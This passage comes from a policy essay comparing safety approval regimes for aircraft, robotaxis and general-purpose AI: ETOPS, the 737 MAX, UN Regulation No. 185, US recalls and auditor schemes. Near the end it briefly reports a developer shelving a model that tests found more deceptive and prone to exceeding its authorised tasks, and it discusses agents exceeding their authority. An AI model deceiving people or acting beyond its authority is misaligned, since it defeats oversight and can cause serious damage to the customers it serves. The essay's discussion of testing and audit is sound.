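The untested assumption was that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and correct it with the normal controls. Boeing therefore rated such an activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's simulator tests made the tail move by itself but left out the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In both accidents, that fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed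 and altitude. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020), one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

There was also no fixed point at which the aircraft had to stop flying. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about four and a half months after the first. A certificate for a robotaxi service could fail in the same way if it was based on the assumption that remote assistants would answer correctly, and they had been tested only when few cars needed help.

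### Four questions for the present schemes

ETOPS gives a clear answer to each question in the table. Most of the newer schemes answer one or two of them well.

| Scheme | What must someone show beforehand? | Who checks? | What may then grow? | What triggers a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETOPS | A low shutdown rate and a year at the previous step | The FAA | Distance from an airport, up to the next step | Too many shutdowns, or a newly found shared fault |
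| UN Regulation No. 185 | A safety case, audited safety management and test results | A national approval authority | The number of vehicles of the approved type | The authority's judgement, informed by the manufacturer's reports |
| European drafts on AI in aviation | Trustworthy AI and a sound development process | Aviation authorities | Nothing yet | Existing powers over aircraft |
| San Francisco's proposed permits | Good performance so far | State regulators, if they adopt the idea | Robotaxi service, in increments | Performance below the permit's standard |
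| US federal vehicle rules | The manufacturer's own certification | Nobody in advance | Fleets and routes, subject to state permits | A safety defect, or an order from a state |
| US developers of general-purpose AI | Mostly the company's own tests | The company, with outside auditors to follow | Users and tasks | Mostly the company's own decision |

### The UN rules for automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). They come in two versions with similar content because two treaties cover vehicle rules. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify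 their own vehicles. Each country decides how much of No. 26 to put into national law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

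The central document in the draft global regulation on autonomous vehicles is the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes the other evidence it requires. Manufacturers need a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers the vehicle from development until after its sale, with periodic internal and independent audits. They must support their claims with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

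The draft sets no numerical limits on performance. It requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no finite number of tests could confirm. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from service than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach is probably the only way to write one rule for shuttles, lorries and robotaxis. But it relies heavily on each authority's skill, and a manufacturer can use an approval from a less demanding authority elsewhere.

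The rules test safe-fail behaviour to some extent. Gardner notes that a vehicle must respond appropriately to failures as well as to normal and critical situations. The rules also support auditability by requiring vehicles to store safety-relevant data and manufacturers to report serious incidents. An audit of the safety management system, however, tests whether the company has good procedures. These make good evidence more likely, but an auditor could approve them without seeing a car lose its connection to a remote assistant.

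The approval process is weakest on growth in the number of vehicles. According to Sidley, a manufacturer has to describe the operating domain by geography, type of road, speed, weather, lighting and traffic. That list does not include the number of vehicles, so a manufacturer could presumably get approval with evidence from 50 cars and then sell 5,000 to operators in one city.

The drafting group has begun to discuss some of the gaps. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts remote support into four kinds, from watching a fleet to driving a car from a distance. It also suggests possible new requirements for what a vehicle must do when the support it expects does not arrive, which would directly address the San Francisco blackout. Another British paper lists open questions about a vehicle's duties after it has reached a mitigated risk condition. Japan has raised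 the problem that when a single AI model does the entire driving task, investigators may be unable to reproduce its decisions or find the root cause of an accident.

Authorities also need a way to notice trouble before people are hurt. The European Commission presented research on warning signs, using records of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is promising for rear-end collisions, but it is little evidence that the measure would flag a car that stops in front of a fire engine, where the distance to the vehicle ahead may look safe.

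Guidance on how to apply the rules will probably come after Regulation No. 185 itself. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some countries wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and said they should not count as definitive validation of the technology.

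National schemes may go further. China told the working group that its regulation builds on the global draft with more detailed provisions. Britain will use the UN rules for the technical side of approval, but its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 adds separate authorisation of vehicles, licensing of operators and supervision in use. Licensing the operator is useful because the operator, not the manufacturer, decides how many assistants are on duty. Much of the detailed British legislation was still to come when Gardner wrote in July 2026.

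### Aviation's unfinished rules for machine learning

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA says the specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and aim to maintain the current level of safety. They would first apply to the areas of aviation that the Act names, and the framework could later extend to others. NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal, so no manufacturer can yet gain or lose an approval under it.

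Manufacturers will also need an accepted method of building the software. DO-178C provides one for conventional code, and the planned equivalent for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December. Supporting information, worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) are not due until June 2027.

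ED-324 mainly covers how engineers develop and check a learned component. The older rules on fail-safe design stay in force and govern whether the aircraft survives that component's failure. If the first edition covers only the less critical assurance levels, as Bezzecchi and colleagues expect, aviation will in effect stage its approvals by severity. Learned components would start in functions where a malfunction does limited harm, and regulators would gain experience before considering functions whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Robotaxis have no comparable low-severity starting point, because even a single car can kill someone.

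### San Francisco's proposed permits

San Francisco's county transportation authority has adopted a final report on a "conceptual" permit framework for automated vehicles. The authority supports automated driving if companies deploy it in increments, and it wants permits to depend on performance (SFCTA, 2026). This approach is closer to ETOPS than anything in the UN rules. But state agencies decide which robotaxis may operate in California, so the framework has no legal force unless they or the federal government adopt it. The authority's staff have been lobbying both.

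Performance-based permits require data that companies mostly do not publish. SFCTA's staff advised on a federal bill, the AV Safety Data Act, that would make companies disclose how far their driverless cars travel and when the cars stop unexpectedly or block emergency vehicles. A regulator could then calculate blockages per million miles and hold back an expansion if the rate was too high. A House subcommittee considered the bill in January 2026.

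Such a permit would be based on an operator's past record. It would partly cover auditability, because somebody has to be able to check the figures, but it would test safe-fail behaviour only for events that had already happened. Waymo's cars had got through several small outages before the blackout of December 2025, and a permit based on that record would probably have let the company grow. The city would need to add drills for larger events.

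### Self-certification and recall

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet existing safety standards, and they do not need federal approval before selling them. If a safety defect appears later, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, which means notifying the regulator and providing a remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, so the cars may not need to go to a workshop.

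Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, each for 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers says appears to be the company's whole driverless fleet. The recall for closed freeway lanes followed the incidents described in the previous section, in which nobody was hurt. In one of them, according to Rivers, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Waymo has switched off freeway driving nationwide in the meantime.

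The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer and a collision occurred. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The repair was fast, and the update was already on the road when the public learned of the defect.

The school-bus case shows why somebody should check a repair. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they could pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping for it. The company said that every affected car had the new software by 17 November 2025. Most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations during the 2025 school year. On 6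 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the agency will also look for the causes. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

In this system, a remedy is complete when every car has received it. A certifier would ask for evidence of how the repaired cars behave. To support a claim that they illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 encounters without a violation. If its fleet met 300 stopped buses a day, the test would take ten school days, and safety drivers could prevent any harm during it. The test would have to include the remote assistants, because in the Austin case of January 2026 the car stopped correctly and a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.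 An update to the car's bus detector would not have prevented that error.

Recalls don't test in advance whether a system fails safely or can be audited. They respond to errors that someone has noticed and reported, and the fleet can keep growing in the meantime. One strength of the recall system is that a software company can withdraw a capability from thousands of vehicles within hours or days. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways resembles the cut in diversion time for the 787, since the cars still work on ordinary streets. In California, the state's regulator had to order the withdrawal first.

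Federal guidance may change some of this. NHTSA last published guidance on automated driving in 2017. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a comprehensive new version. The planned chapters, as GlobalAutoRegs lists them, include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and dealings with emergency services. The new guidance will be voluntary, and the public comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA had also proposed a voluntary evaluation and oversight programme in January 2025. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that the United States still had no federal regulation comparable to the EU's and would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

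### Developers of general-purpose AI

Outside checks on general-purpose AI are only beginning. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have hired their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

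Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026. It is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028.

Both schemes let someone outside the development team carry out checks, which US vehicle rules don't do before a sale. Their instructions will determine what they test. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety policy is testing the company's procedures, as the auditor of a car maker's safety management system does. To test auditability, the auditor would have to pick real actions by a deployed agent and reconstruct them from the records. To test safe-fail behaviour, the auditor could send forbidden commands through the agent's account,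 or cut off a supplier and see what customers are left with.

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after its own safety tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

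OpenAI stopped a product because of the tests, despite heavy commercial pressure. But the decision was internal, and no one outside the company could have objected if it had decided otherwise. Unlike safe-fail tests, alignment tests estimate how often a model misbehaves, which is p in Jones and colleagues' formula for liability. The damage from each lapse, C, depends on what the customer has connected the model to. A model that exceeds its authority once in 10,000 tasks may be harmless in an account that can only read files but ruinous in one that can delete a production database.

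### How each scheme treats updates

ETOPS ties approval to a documented configuration. For each combination of airframe and engine, the FAA approves a list of the parts, maintenance tasks and procedures that long flights require, and the airline must keep its aircraft to that list. Changed designs must also be reassessed, as usual, but the 737 MAX is a warning that reassessment works only if the regulator learns about the change and understands it.

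The UN handles vehicle software updates mainly through an older rule, Regulation No. 156. Unlike conventional vehicle regulations, it works by audit, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The auditor examines how the manufacturer manages updates in general. A document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that AI in regulated safety systems does not keep learning while the car is driving. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before a controlled update. In September 2026 the working group adopted amendments on software identification, which should make it easier to tell which version a car was running.

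This is sound in principle, but "assess again" can mean anything from repeating all the tests to briefly arguing that nothing important has changed. An authority that wanted more certainty could require every new version to be tested with a fixed set of injected errors, since this takes only a few hours in simulation.

In aviation, an approved network would normally stay frozen. Retraining it would count as a change to the aircraft's design, and the manufacturer would have to reassess the network without traceable code. Neither of the European drafts is final, so it is still unclear how much of the old evidence a manufacturer could reuse.

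US federal rules let a company install a software update without prior approval. The regulator becomes involved if the update repairs or creates a safety defect. Under San Francisco's idea of performance-based permits, a good record over ten million miles may come mostly from software no longer in use. Counting only the miles driven since the last major change would give companies a reason to delay useful repairs. A better rule might count the older miles in full only if the new version passes a fixed set of tests on the scenarios that caused trouble before.

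AI developers normally repeat their tests on each new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra after GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Auditors who come once a year will struggle to keep up. OpenAI planned one model for October and released another in November, so an annual auditor may examine a version that customers have already stopped using. Smaller changes are even harder to follow, since a new instruction or tool can alter what an agent does while the model's name stays the same. Auditors could allow for this by checking how the company decides which changes need new tests, then choosing a few past updates at random to see whether it ran the tests those updates needed.
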